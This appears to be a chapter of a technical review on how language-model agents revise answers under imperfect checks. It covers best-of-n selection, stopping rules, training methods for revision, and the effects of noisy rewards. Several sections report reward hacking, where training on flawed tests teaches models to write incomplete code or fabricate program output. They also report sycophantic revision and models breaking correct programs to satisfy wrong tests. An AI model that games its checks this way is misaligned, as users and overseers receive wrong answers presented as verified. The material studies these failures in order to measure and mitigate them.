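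An agent can also adjust the plan as it works. Once the check has accepted an answer, more attempts at that task don't improve the odds of submitting a correct one if the agent picks at random among accepted answers. On competitive programming problems, stopping there saved 5% to 25% of the budget. Using that budget on unsolved problems raised success by an average of 0.56 points over the fixed plan. Some unsolved tasks are a poor use of it, however. *Give Up to Get More*, a 2026 paper on dividing attempts between tasks, found that wrong answers were longer than right ones in every workload and that inputs with low pass rates led to longer outputs. Concentrating on solvable tasks therefore saves tokens as well as attempts.

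The pilot has to resemble the tasks and models in use. When Iyengar used the 16 oldest of 175 coding agents to predict how many issues the later ones would solve, every forecasting method's estimate was far too low. SPLIT also assumes that attempts at the same task are independent, although a model may write nearly the same wrong answer many times.

### Submitting the highest-scoring answer

If a check gives scores, an agent can make n attempts and submit the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n. The winning score usually overstates how good the answer is. Suppose every answer is equally good, but each score includes normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of one point. The highest of ten scores will be about 1.5 points too high on average, and the highest of a hundred about 2.5 points. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf,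 Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

Random error makes the winning score misleading without making the winning answer worse. True quality falls when bad answers get a disproportionate share of the highest scores. For example, suppose the chance that an answer is right depends on its score as follows.

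| Score | Share of answers | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| Lower half | 50% | 30% |
| Between the lower half and the top 5% | 45% | 70% |
| Top 5% | 5% | 20% |

A single answer is right 47.5% of the time. Submitting the highest-scoring of four answers raises accuracy to 58.2%, because the agent usually avoids answers in the lower half of scores and rarely draws one from the top 5%, where only 20% are right. With 20 attempts, the agent draws at least one top-5% answer 64% of the time and submits the highest-scoring one, so accuracy drops to 37.9%. With more attempts, accuracy approaches 20%, while the submitted answer's score keeps rising.

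More generally, let r(u) be the average true quality of answers whose score is at percentile u, where u runs from 0 to 1. The expected quality of the highest-scoring answer is

Q(n) = ∫₀¹ r(u) · n · uⁿ⁻¹ du.

Khalaf and colleagues call the n at which quality peaks the *hacking threshold*. Q changes direction at most once when quality rises with the score up to some point and falls beyond it, as in the example. Their theorem claims this for any true reward, which is too strong, because quality could recover among the very highest scores and make Q rise, fall and rise again.

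Their remedy, HedgeTune, finds the peak from a set of answers that have both proxy scores and true scores. It converts the proxy scores to percentiles and solves for the n at which a small increase would leave Q unchanged. The developer does this once and then limits the agent to that many attempts. Another option is to keep n fixed and rely less on the score. In *soft best-of-n*, the agent chooses each answer with probability proportional to e raised to λ times its score. At λ = 0 the agent chooses at random, and at very large λ it almost always chooses the answer with the top score. HedgeTune can find the best λ in the same way.

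Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 60,000 responses to one prompt, using a proxy they deliberately reversed for the top 5% of scores. With about 50 or more attempts per choice, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ earned roughly 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. They also trained small scoring models on preference labels, a quarter of which were wrong. When true quality peaked and then fell, tuning λ recovered the peak. When a proxy always conflicted with the true reward, the best λ was zero, which means ignoring the score. Tuning requires true scores, and if these come from a stronger judge, tuning can correct only the errors that judge does not share.

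Submitting the top-scoring answer works well on some tasks but not others. Iyengar tested this with a score that combined many weak checks. On MATH-500, the top-scoring answers were 86% to 93% accurate, compared with about 81% for answers selected by judge verdicts. On GPQA, they were about 43% accurate, which was worse than using a single judge call.

### When the attempts are revisions

Each revision starts from the previous answer, so the chance of being right changes from turn to turn. The formula *t*p / s still gives the chance that an accepted version is right, as long as p is the chance that this version is right before it is checked and the error rates still apply to it.

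Revising a rejected answer can work better or worse than starting again. In the earlier example with *t* = 0.9, *f* = 0.2 and a starting accuracy of 50%, revising until the check accepted an answer produced a right answer 75.7% of the time. Making fresh attempts until the same check accepted one would raise this to 81.8%. After the first rejection, a revision was right a third of the time, compared with half the time for a fresh attempt. With more useful feedback, revision could do better than fresh attempts.

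Unlike an extra independent attempt, a revision can replace a right answer with a wrong one. The agent can save every version to avoid losing the right answer, but then it needs a way to choose between them. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) works out when to stop if the agent keeps the highest-scoring version and each turn costs money. It assumes that the gains from another turn shrink as the score rises, which was true in the paper's data. The best rule is then to stop once the score reaches a fixed threshold, regardless of how many turns remain. If another turn isn't worth its cost now, it won't be worth it later, because the saved version's score never falls.

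They tested the rule on programs scored for speed and memory use, with a score of zero for any program that failed its tests. Three models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, made most of their gains in the first three or four rounds, while the cost grew steadily. In every setting, the fixed threshold balanced score and cost better than fixed limits of one to six rounds. But this analysis treats the score as the true value of the answer. If the score is wrong, the agent can save an overrated version and stop.

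*Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) allows for errors in the check. Its rule has the same form as Liu and Meng's but replaces average accuracy with b, the agent's estimate of the probability that its current answer is right. The agent stops once b reaches C / (1 − R + C), the accuracy limit in the two-rate model. Errors in the check do not change this threshold, but they make it harder to tell which side of it an answer is on.

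Suppose a revision repairs 30% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones. Revising then helps only when b, the probability that the current answer is right, is below 75%. The first answer has a 50% chance of being right, and the check accepts 90% of right answers (*t* = 0.9) and 20% of wrong ones (*f* = 0.2). If the check accepts the first answer, b rises to 82% and the agent stops. If the check rejects it, b falls to 11%, and one revision raises it to 37%. If the check then accepts the revised answer, b reaches only 72%, so the agent revises again. The same verdict leaves b lower this time because the revised answer was less likely to be right before the check than the first answer was.

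Wu and colleagues tested this rule with eight judge calls per version and up to five revisions. In some tests, they made revision harmful by changing numbers or conditions in the revising model's copy of the problem. The table shows final accuracy on school mathematics problems. Under the margin rule, the agent replaces its saved version only if a new one receives at least five more votes, out of eight, than the saved one.

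| Model and setting | *t* − *f* | First answer | Always five revisions | Belief rule | Margin rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, normal problems | 0.39 | 74.0% | 87.5% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, altered problems | 0.46 | 70.0% | 11.6% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, altered problems | 0.03 | 80.3% | 5.7% | 22.3% | 79.3% |

With altered problems, accuracy also depended on which version was submitted. For Qwen2.5 3B, submitting the first version that a majority of votes accepted gave 69.0% accuracy, while submitting the last such version gave 50.4%. In this setting, the belief rule's lead over the first answer was too small to be reliable.

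The belief rule failed for Llama because its judge accepted right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate. The method infers the judge's error rates from the pattern of votes without knowing which answers are right, and these votes contained almost no information. It estimated that the judge rejected 8% of right answers, but the real figure was 61%. The agent therefore took rejections as strong evidence of mistakes and revised right answers into wrong ones. The margin rule does not need these estimates and avoided most of the damage, but it gained less when revision was useful.

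These models are small and old, and the altered problems exaggerate the harm that ordinary revision does. The belief rule also needs estimates of R and C, which Wu and colleagues obtained from up to 300 labelled pairs of answers, each with one answer from before a revision and one from after. As in Iyengar's pilot, someone has to know the ground truth for a sample of tasks before the agent can decide well on the rest.

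## Training models to revise their answers from feedback

Stopping and selection rules make the best use of an agent's existing repair rate. Training can raise that rate, but the most common kind of training raises it only slightly.

### Why training on single answers does not teach revision

In standard reinforcement learning for mathematics or programming, the model reads a question, gives one answer and earns a reward if the answer is right. It is never shown its own wrong answer followed by feedback, so it isn't trained to respond to that feedback. Training also makes its answers less varied, because the updates shift probability towards answers that earned rewards.

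This loss of variety matters when the agent has to try again. Let q(y) be the probability of answer y, and suppose that the model ignores the feedback, so that q stays the same on every turn. Two attempts then give the same answer with probability

Σ q(y)².

If a model gives one answer half the time and five others 10% of the time each, the probability that it gives the same answer twice in a row is 30%. If training raises the share of the most common answer to 95%, that probability rises to at least 90%. This helps if the most common answer is right, but if it is wrong, the agent will keep giving it however often the user objects.

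Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*. When a model trained on single answers failed a question five times in a row, it gave the same wrong answer all five times in about 70% of cases. They also compared existing models before and after such training. The share of distinct answers fell from 78.0% to 65.7% for a model with 32 billion parameters and from 38.0% to 15.4% for one with 1.5 billion.

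Two methods from 2024, RISE and SCoRe, directly trained models to revise their answers. RISE fine-tuned models on sequences of attempts in which later answers improved on earlier ones. SCoRe used reinforcement learning on repeated attempts at mathematics problems, but did not tell the model whether its first attempt was right. *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Du and Fu, 2025) points out that this gives the model a strong incentive to copy its first answer, and that SCoRe needed two carefully tuned training stages to prevent the copying. Many later methods avoid this problem by asking for another attempt only after a wrong answer.

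### Telling the model only to try again

*Unary Feedback as Observation*, a method from Liu, Wang and colleagues, uses minimal feedback, called "unary" because there is only one possible message. The model attempts a question with a known answer. If it is wrong, the method adds "Try again" to the conversation and the model makes another attempt, up to a limit of five in the main experiments. The conversation ends at the first right answer. The method works with any set of questions with known answers, and nobody has to write critiques.

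A right answer on turn n earns a reward of γⁿ. With γ = 0.5, that is 0.5 on the first turn, 0.25 on the second and 0.125 on the third. The reward also includes a penalty for repetition,

λ(1 − E/T),

where E is the number of different answers in T turns and λ sets the size of the penalty. Five copies of one wrong answer cost 0.8λ, while five different wrong answers cost nothing. During training with this penalty, the share of answers that were not repeats rose from 80% to over 90%. The shrinking reward cut the number of attempts by about 10%, compared with a constant reward, and did not lower the success rate.

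Liu, Wang and colleagues report that models trained over several turns had a success rate up to 14% higher than models trained to give a single answer. On mathematics problems, the gain within five attempts was 5.5 to 10.9 percentage points across five Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. For Qwen2.5 3B, success rose from 79.7% to 88.5%. Part of the gain may come from the test method, because the baseline made five independent attempts, while the model trained over several turns could see its earlier failures and rule them out. When both models made five attempts in sequence, the one trained over several turns still did better, by a little over 6% in relative terms.

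The benefit often carried over to other subjects. After training on mathematics, the same Qwen model correctly answered 60.9% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a test of specialist knowledge, compared with 48.3% after single-answer training. But there were exceptions. For example, the success rate of Llama 3.2 3B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, fell from 44.5% to 39.8%.

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) came to the opposite conclusion in *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5 3B on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, allowing up to eight turns. Training over several turns brought no clear gain in eight-turn accuracy and made the model worse at answering in a single turn. This decline was smaller when successes in later turns earned a smaller reward.

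Two details of this experiment make the disagreement less sharp. First, GSM8K leaves little room for improvement, and Liu, Wang and colleagues also found only a small gain there for the same model, from 93.0% to 95.3%. Second, Liu, Song and colleagues removed random sampling during testing. Eight separate attempts at a question would then be nearly identical, and together little more likely to succeed than one. If so, the model trained on single answers gained almost nothing from its chances to revise, since its eight-turn accuracy was close to its accuracy on separate attempts. The other model gave worse first answers and caught up by revising them. On this reading, the training did teach revision but made first answers worse.

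Chung and colleagues' results also suggest that models can be trained to revise. They trained a small mathematics model over several attempts, telling it after each failure that its answer was wrong and how many attempts remained. A second attempt then raised its average accuracy on five benchmarks from 45.6% to 52.5%. When the same model was trained to give a single answer, a second attempt raised accuracy only from 42.3% to 43.2%. These figures imply that the second attempt corrected roughly 13% of wrong first answers after multi-attempt training and 2% after single-answer training. Two further attempts raised the multi-attempt model's accuracy only to 53.8%.

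The model trained on several attempts also gave slightly better first answers on average, but this is weak evidence of a general benefit. Its lead was about six problems, all from two small competition sets. On two larger sets, MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, single-answer training gave better first answers.

### Critiques from a teacher that knows the answer

A model can learn more from a critique than from a bare "Try again", but training requires a large supply of good critiques. Klissarov and colleagues get them from a teacher model that can see the solution. Their method is called reinforcement learning with language feedback, or RL2F. One training conversation runs as follows:

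1. The student model reads a problem and answers it.
2. A program checks the answer against the known solution or a set of tests. If the answer is right, the student earns a reward of 1 and the conversation ends.
3. If it is wrong, the teacher reads the conversation and the solution, then explains the mistake without revealing the answer.
4. The student tries again. If it runs out of turns, the reward is 0.
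5. After the conversation, reinforcement learning updates the student's weights.

The teacher can be a copy of the student, because its advantage comes from seeing the solution.

A teacher could make the task trivial by giving the answer away. Klissarov and colleagues checked for this with a text search and a judge model, and found it in 0.3% of cases on average when testing existing Gemini and GPT models. This rate covers only messages that reveal the solution. A teacher can still solve much of the problem for the student with a hint, as when one told a student which term to remove from a differential equation.

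The researchers first trained Gemma 3 12B on Omni-MATH and tested it on 500 other problems from the same collection. Single-answer reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on worked solutions improved first answers about as much as RL2F did, but the model trained with RL2F gained more from each further turn of feedback, so its lead kept growing. On LiveCodeBench, where the teacher could see the tests, single-answer training on mathematics barely helped, but RL2F training, also only on mathematics, improved the programs the model wrote in later turns.

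The method also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger model that reasons at length before it answers. After training on a private set of difficult mathematics problems, Flash nearly matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on HardMath2, a set of graduate-level problems, when both received a teacher's feedback. The table shows Flash's success rates on other kinds of problem, also with a teacher's feedback.

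| Task | Before training | Single-answer training | RL2F |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI (grid puzzles) | 20.5% | 20.5% | 23.6% |
| Codeforces (programming) | 33.3% | 32.8% | 37.0% |
| Linguini (language puzzles) | 42.0% | 42.4% | 56.0% |

The average gain over the untrained model was about seven points, but two-thirds of it came from Linguini. Results were similarly uneven on ten tasks without a teacher, including games, maze navigation and film recommendations. RL2F did better than both alternatives on seven of them, with an average gain of about five points over the untrained model. Most of this gain came from a puzzle about grouping related words, where the score rose from 53 to 72, and from mazes, where it rose from 75 to 87.5. On a code-editing task, the score fell from 21.3 to 18.7.

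Klissarov and colleagues attribute the improvement to the model changing its approach more readily. In their examples, the untrained Gemini model repeated the same wrong answer after precise corrections, at one point without any reasoning. The trained model worked through each hint and tried a different approach. These are a few selected conversations, but they are consistent with the repetition that Liu, Wang and colleagues measured.

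In an extension of the method, the student also learns to predict the teacher's messages. It sees the conversation but not the solution, so it can predict a criticism well only if it can find the fault itself. After training, the model criticises its own answer and then revises it. This considerably improved its self-correction, and the model did even better with its own critiques than with those of the teacher that had the solution. The reason is unclear, but Klissarov and colleagues suggest that learning from a teacher that has the solution prevents the loops that models can fall into when they criticise themselves.

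### Learning one revision at a time from test results

Long conversations are slow to generate, and methods like RL2F need new ones after each update. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces this generation time for programming by storing conversations and training on one revision at a time.

The shortcut relies on a property of programming tasks called one-step recoverability. Each new program replaces the last, so a bad attempt does not limit how good the next one can be. In the median example, the agent forgot to sort the list on its first turn but could still have written a perfect function on its second. An agent that has sent a wrong email cannot undo it so easily. If each program earns a reward R between 0 and 1, a bad program y costs an ideal agent

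max R − R(y),

which is at most 1. The loss is confined to one turn, however many turns remain. In other tasks, an early mistake could also cost the rewards of all the later turns.

A real model may fail to recover even when recovery is possible, for example because it copies its earlier mistake. Chen, Chen and colleagues therefore filtered their training conversations. They had a reference model generate 16 conversations per problem, each with up to three turns. They kept conversations with at least one correct program and removed problems that were too easy. From the rest, they selected up to four conversations per problem with the most varied rewards and cut each into partial conversations.

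The model in training reads a partial conversation hₙ and writes the next program, yₙ. Its objective is the average reward over the T turns,

J = (1/T) Σₙ E[R(yₙ)],

where the histories come from the stored conversations and the new programs come from the model. In the conversation, the model sees the result of one failed public test. The reward R is the share of hidden tests that the new program passes, which is a much better estimate of ground truth.

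As the model changes, its own conversations start to differ from the stored ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues proved that the resulting loss is at most of order T√η, where T is the length of the conversation and η limits how far the model's output probabilities may move from those of the reference model. The guarantee is therefore weaker for long conversations and for models that change a lot. The advantage of using stored conversations is that the model writes only one program per training example. By a rough estimate, COBALT used about a third as much processor time per example as VeRPO, a method that trains on whole conversations, not counting the processor time needed to collect the stored conversations.

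On 175 recent LiveCodeBench problems, with eight revisions, COBALT raised the accuracy of R1-Distill 8B from 22.7% to 31.7% and that of Qwen3 8B from 32.3% to 38.5%. Ordinary training on single programs raised accuracy to 27.7% and 34.7%, about four points below COBALT for each model. Both COBALT-trained models kept improving beyond the three turns used in training.

A comparison with VeRPO suggests that much of COBALT's gain came from revision. Qwen3 8B trained with COBALT solved 26.8% of the problems on its first attempt and 34.9% after three revisions. With VeRPO, it solved 29.1% on its first attempt but reached only 33.1%. The two methods used different training data, so the comparison is only approximate.

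COBALT helps most on problems that the reference model sometimes solves. On a separate set of 250 problems, accuracy rose from 30.1% to 57.4% where 25% to 50% of the reference model's series included a correct program. It rose only from 2.1% to 7.9% where fewer than 25% did. It rose from 87.4% to 92.6% where more than 75% did, since there was little room left for improvement.

### Bringing the lesson back to the first answer

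Users usually want a right answer the first time, and skill at revision does not necessarily help a model give one. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B learned from critiques written by the much larger Qwen3 235B but received none in the main tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning over two turns improved its second answers, but usually improved its first answers little more than single-answer training did.

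Song, Chen and colleagues propose two ways to use critiques to improve a model's first answers. In *self-distillation*, the model answers a question, reads a critique and answers again. Training then makes the second answer more likely when the model sees only the question.

The size of each update depends on what the second answer is compared with. Suppose one of eight first answers is right, and all eight second answers are right after critiques. If training compares the second answers with each other, each has an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing. This is common when feedback works well. If each second answer has a 95% chance of being right, all eight are right 66% of the time. Song, Chen and colleagues instead subtract the average reward of the first answers from the reward of each second answer. In the example, that average is 0.125, so each second answer has an advantage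 of 0.875.

The model writes its second answers after reading a critique, but training updates its probability of giving those answers without the critique. A standard correction multiplies each update by the ratio of the answer's probability without the critique to its probability with it. This removes the bias in theory, but the ratio is a product over every token, so it can vary enormously for long answers. In the experiments, training was more stable and gave better results without the correction.

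The second method, *feedback modelling*, uses ordinary two-turn training but also trains the model to predict the critique, much like the extension of RL2F. Its advantage is clearest when right answers are rare. If one answer in a thousand is right, the model needs about a thousand attempts to get a useful signal from rewards, but it can learn from the critique of every wrong answer.

The table shows first-answer accuracy after training. In the first two rows, the model solves logic puzzles about who is lying and finds shortest paths. For MATH-500, it trained on a separate dataset, DeepMath.

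| Task | Before training | Single-answer training | Ordinary two-turn training | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| MATH-500 | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |

The gains are largest on puzzles, where the training and test problems are alike. Binary Matrix is an exception, since two-turn training reached 95% without either new method.

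When Song and colleagues replaced the critiques with a statement of whether the answer was correct, self-distillation did worse, so the content of the critiques mattered. Some of that content may be knowledge that the larger model had and the student lacked. The experiment does not separate the benefit of receiving this knowledge from the benefit of learning through revision.

Feedback modelling also let the student criticise its own answers at test time. Self-criticism helped it more than it helped a model trained by reward alone, but the improvement levelled off after a few rounds.

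### Critics that guide each step

In a longer task, such as shopping on a website, an agent can receive a critique before each action rather than only after a complete answer. In *The Lighthouse of Language*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained one version of Llama 3 8B to write these critiques and another to use them, a method called *critique-guided improvement*.

At each step, the acting model proposes five actions. The critic assesses whether each action would help with the task, is allowed and avoids wasted effort, then grades it and suggests a revision. The acting model reads the critiques and chooses its final action. To train the critic, Yang, Ye and colleagues had GPT-4 write critiques with access to an expert's solution, and kept the critiques from successful runs. The critic learned to write similar critiques without access to the solution.

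The table gives average scores out of 100 on online shopping (WebShop), simulated science experiments (ScienceWorld) and a crafting game (TextCraft).

| Source of feedback | Untrained acting model | Acting model trained on expert examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 51.7 |
| Acting model's own critiques | 10.2 | 34.1 |
| Model that only scores actions | 23.6 | 56.1 |
| GPT-4o critiques | 32.3 | 54.0 |
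| Trained critic | 61.4 | 62.2 |

The small critic did better than GPT-4o, but it had learned from expert solutions in the same environments, so its success shows the value of that information more than any general skill at criticism. On WebShop, poor critiques from GPT-4o lowered the score of the acting model trained on expert examples from 76.1 without critiques to 55.7.

The trained critic raised the untrained model's score by 49 points, but raised the score of the model trained on expert examples by only 11. The model trained on expert examples had less room to improve, but it may also have become less responsive to advice, like the models trained on single answers. Yang, Ye and colleagues therefore trained the acting model on its own successful runs with the critic, including the critiques and the actions that followed them. After three rounds, the average score was 74.2, compared with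 58.2 after three rounds of training on successful runs without critiques. In the first round, leaving out the critique-action pairs lowered the score from 68.5 to 50.4, so practice in using critiques was an important part of the gain.

ScienceWorld accounted for more than three-quarters of the final 16-point lead. Yang and colleagues drew their ScienceWorld training tasks from the benchmark's test set, so the gain there may be inflated if any of those tasks also appeared in the evaluation. On WebShop, the method scored two points lower than training without critiques.

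*ProCeedRL* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a critic only during training, so the finished agent can work without one. It focuses on tasks where mistakes build on each other. For example, a vague search query brings back irrelevant pages, which then mislead the agent in its next decision. One-step recoverability describes such tasks poorly, and a critique at the end may come too late.

In this method, a critic scores each step from 0 to 10 after seeing its result. If the score is 3 or lower, the system returns the task to its state before that step, and a model redoes the step with the critique in view. The run then continues from the new step. Half of the training runs use this help. The reward depends on whether the whole run succeeds. Failed runs do not count against the redone steps, because lowering the probability of actions the agent would not have chosen itself can make training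 unstable.

The critic receives instructions but no special training. For web searches, Gao, Guo and colleagues used the larger DeepSeek V3 as the critic. For ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, Qwen3 8B acted as its own critic. ProCeedRL raised the accuracy of Qwen3 8B by 2.8 to 5.9 points over standard reinforcement learning on five sets of search questions. On unfamiliar household tasks, success rose from 53.2% to 55.2%. Fine-tuning on the successful runs instead gave 59.0%.

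Training did not give the agent the full benefit of the critic. When the original Qwen3 8B criticized itself and redid steps at test time, its success rate on the unfamiliar household tasks rose from 47.1% to 69.2%, a much higher rate than the trained agents achieved alone.

When Gao and colleagues roughly doubled the number of steps the agent redid during training, its accuracy on MuSiQue, one of the sets of search questions, fell from 29.5% to 19.1%. The extra steps had higher scores, and the agent often replaced an adequate action with a worse one.

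### What these methods need

The methods differ greatly in what they require beyond a model and a set of tasks.

| Method | Feedback in the conversation | Source of the training reward | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unary Feedback as Observation | "Try again" | Known answers | None |
| RL2F | Hints from a teacher | Known answers | Solutions for the teacher to read |
| COBALT | One failed public test | Hidden tests | Stored conversations, some with correct programs |
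| Self-distillation and feedback modelling | Critiques | Known answers; a judge for creative writing | A capable critic during training |
| Critique-guided improvement | Critiques of proposed actions | Success in the environment | Expert solutions, and a critic during use |
| ProCeedRL | Critiques of poor steps | Success of the whole run | A critic during training, and usually tasks that allow steps to be undone |

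In nearly every case, the reward comes from ground truth or a close estimate of it, even when the feedback in the conversation contains little information. In these experiments, for example, the model is told "Try again" only when its answer is wrong. The gains therefore do not show that a model could learn to revise from an imperfect proxy alone. Creative writing is the main exception. Self-distillation raised the score on LitBench, a set of story-writing tasks, from 6.8 out of 10 after single-answer training to 8.8. But a judge model gave those scores too, so they do not separate better writing from a closer fit to what a judge model scores highly.

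Reliable verdicts also affect which skills a model practises. In Unary Feedback as Observation, RL2F and the experiments by Chung and colleagues, the conversation ends at the first right answer. The model therefore practises repairing wrong answers but never defending right ones, and it can learn without penalty that any criticism means it was wrong. Klissarov and colleagues say their training could encourage sycophancy, or agreeing with the user regardless of the truth. COBALT, by contrast, includes conversations that continue after a correct program, and rewards the model for keeping it correct. Even so, Chen and colleagues found that models trained this way sometimes broke correct programs to satisfy a wrong test. Including wrong tests in the training made this less common but did not eliminate it.

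## What happens to training when the reward is wrong

Most of the training methods above took their rewards from known answers or hidden tests. On many tasks a developer has neither, and has to base the reward on an incomplete test suite or a judge. Some errors in these rewards only slow training, while others teach the model to give wrong answers.

### Errors that cancel out

Suppose a model writes four outputs for one task and the check gives them rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are 1, −1, −1 and 1. Now suppose that, with probability p, the check gets the whole group backwards. The rewards become 0, 1, 1 and 0, and every advantage changes sign. If A is the list of true advantages, the expected advantages are

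(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A.

When one group in five pushes the model the wrong way (p = 0.2), the training signal shrinks to 60% of its true size but keeps its direction, so the model still improves, only more slowly. At p = 0.5 the right and wrong pushes cancel, and above that the model learns the opposite of what it should.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed the more general case where errors depend only on whether an output is right. A right output then earns an average reward of *t* and a wrong one *f*, so the outcome depends on the difference, J = *t* − *f*. Let w be the share of wrong answers to a question, σ the standard deviation of the rewards and η the size of the updates. In their idealised model of training,

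rate of change of w = −η × (J / σ) × w²(1 − w)².

If J is positive, the share of wrong answers, w, eventually falls to zero, however high the error rates are. If J is zero, training favors neither right nor wrong answers, and if J is negative, wrong answers take over. When Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B on Python problems, accuracy rose in runs where J was above about zero and fell in runs where it was below, as predicted.

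The delay can be long. Without false rejections, training for ten times as many steps eventually cuts wrong answers to about a hundredth, but with them it cuts wrong answers only to about a tenth. This is because by then nearly all outputs are right, and false rejections cause most of the differences in reward within a group. Real training runs stop well before the long run that the theory describes, so slower learning often means a worse model. Gupta and Joshi report that in the same experiments the model scored 20.8 with clean rewards. At J = 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false approvals.

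### Errors that training reinforces

Suppose instead that the check always accepts one kind of wrong answer. For example, a model writes four median functions, but the tests use only lists of odd length.

| Function | True reward | True advantage | Reward from the tests | Advantage in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1 | 1.73 | 1 | 1 |
| Sorts, then takes the middle element | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | 1 |
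| Doesn't sort (two functions) | 0 | −0.58 each | 0 | −1 each |

Training makes the second, incomplete function more likely when it should make it less likely. The same happens in every group that contains this function and a rejected one. If all four functions in a group pass, the advantages are zero. No group makes the incomplete function less likely, so nothing cancels the error.

The complete function earns the same reward as the incomplete one, so training does not favour it. In Rad and colleagues' model, when several kinds of answer always earn the full reward, the kind that was most common at the start eventually crowds out the others. Suppose a language model starts by writing the complete function 10% of the time, the incomplete one 30% of the time and functions that the tests reject the other 60%. It ends up writing only the incomplete function, so the proxy reward rises from 40%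 to 100% while true accuracy falls from 10% to zero. This happens even though training looks safe at the start, when the tests accept every right answer and a third of the wrong ones, giving a J of 0.67.

Egashira and colleagues tested such errors by adding them to an exact check for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters. Gupta and Joshi report the accuracy figures below.

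| Planted error | What happened to true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Moderate random errors | Rose more slowly to a similar level |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Rose more slowly to a similar level |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Stalled at a lower level |
| Accepts any output with the word "Certainly" | Stalled at 64.3%, against 85.6% with a clean check |
| Accepts any output with the word "python" | Fell to 0.6% |

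The model could avoid the false rejections by changing its output format, after which the rewards were accurate. The false approvals made further learning impossible. When the check accepted near misses, *f* rose to almost 100% within about 50 steps, so nearly every output earned the same reward and the advantages disappeared.

"Certainly" and "python" had different effects because of what the model wrote alongside them. It mostly added "Certainly" to ordinary, correct working, but with "python" it wrote code and then made up the output, so training rewarded a bad way of doing arithmetic. The initial error rate did not predict the damage. Accepting near misses asymmetrically around the right answer could make accuracy collapse, while a symmetrical pattern with a higher error rate only made it stall.

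A persistent error does less harm if the model cannot learn a general habit that exploits it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied the false approvals that MBPP's original tests already contain. Gupta and Joshi report that these raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed held-out accuracy by only 0.2, and that they did not become more common over 800 steps. This is milder than the median example would suggest, possibly because each gap in the tests rewards a specific mistake on one problem, whereas "python" worked on every problem.

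Developers can also limit how far training follows an error by penalising the model for moving away from its starting point. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, use the known result that the best model under such a penalty gives each output a probability proportional to

(starting probability) × e^(reward / λ),

where λ is the strength of the penalty. If the proxy overrates an output by 0.5, its odds against a correctly rated output are too high by a factor of e^(0.5/λ). That is 2.7 at λ = 0.5 and 148 at λ = 0.1. A weaker penalty allows larger true gains but magnifies errors exponentially. Averaging several reward models reduces the errors only if the models do not share them.

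### How much random error training tolerates

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how random reward errors affect training on programming problems. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 MBPP problems, with 16 outputs per group, and reversed all the test results for some groups at random. They redrew the errors each time a problem came up, so no problem had a permanently wrong reward. They graded the model with correct tests on 90 other problems. The score is the average share of tests passed, with a small deduction for missing code, averaged over two evaluations late in training.

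| Groups reversed | Training runs | Score | Difference from clean training, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.890 | |
| 10% | 6 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 4 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 4 | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 4 | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 4 | 0.355 | −53.5 (−107.3 to +0.3) |

The model stayed within one point of clean training up to 20% error and within about two points at 30%, but did clearly worse at 40%. The intervals allow for a loss of almost three points at 20%, and they leave out the uncertainty from testing on only 90 problems. Each task required only one answer, so the results may not carry over to agents that act over several turns.

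Part of the robustness may come from learning to format answers. The untrained model scored only 0.487, and many of its early outputs were cut off before reaching an answer. Plesner and colleagues added no errors to the penalty for outputs without a code block, so the model always had a reliable incentive to finish its program.

Errors made separately for each output or test result lowered scores more than errors shared by a whole group. At a 10% error rate, Qwen3 8B's best score was 0.900 with clean tests, 0.891 with whole-group errors, 0.864 with separate errors for each output, and 0.854 with separate errors for each test result. The corresponding scores for GLM4 9B were 0.905, 0.900, 0.866, and 0.875. Most of the figures for separate errors come from only one or two runs.

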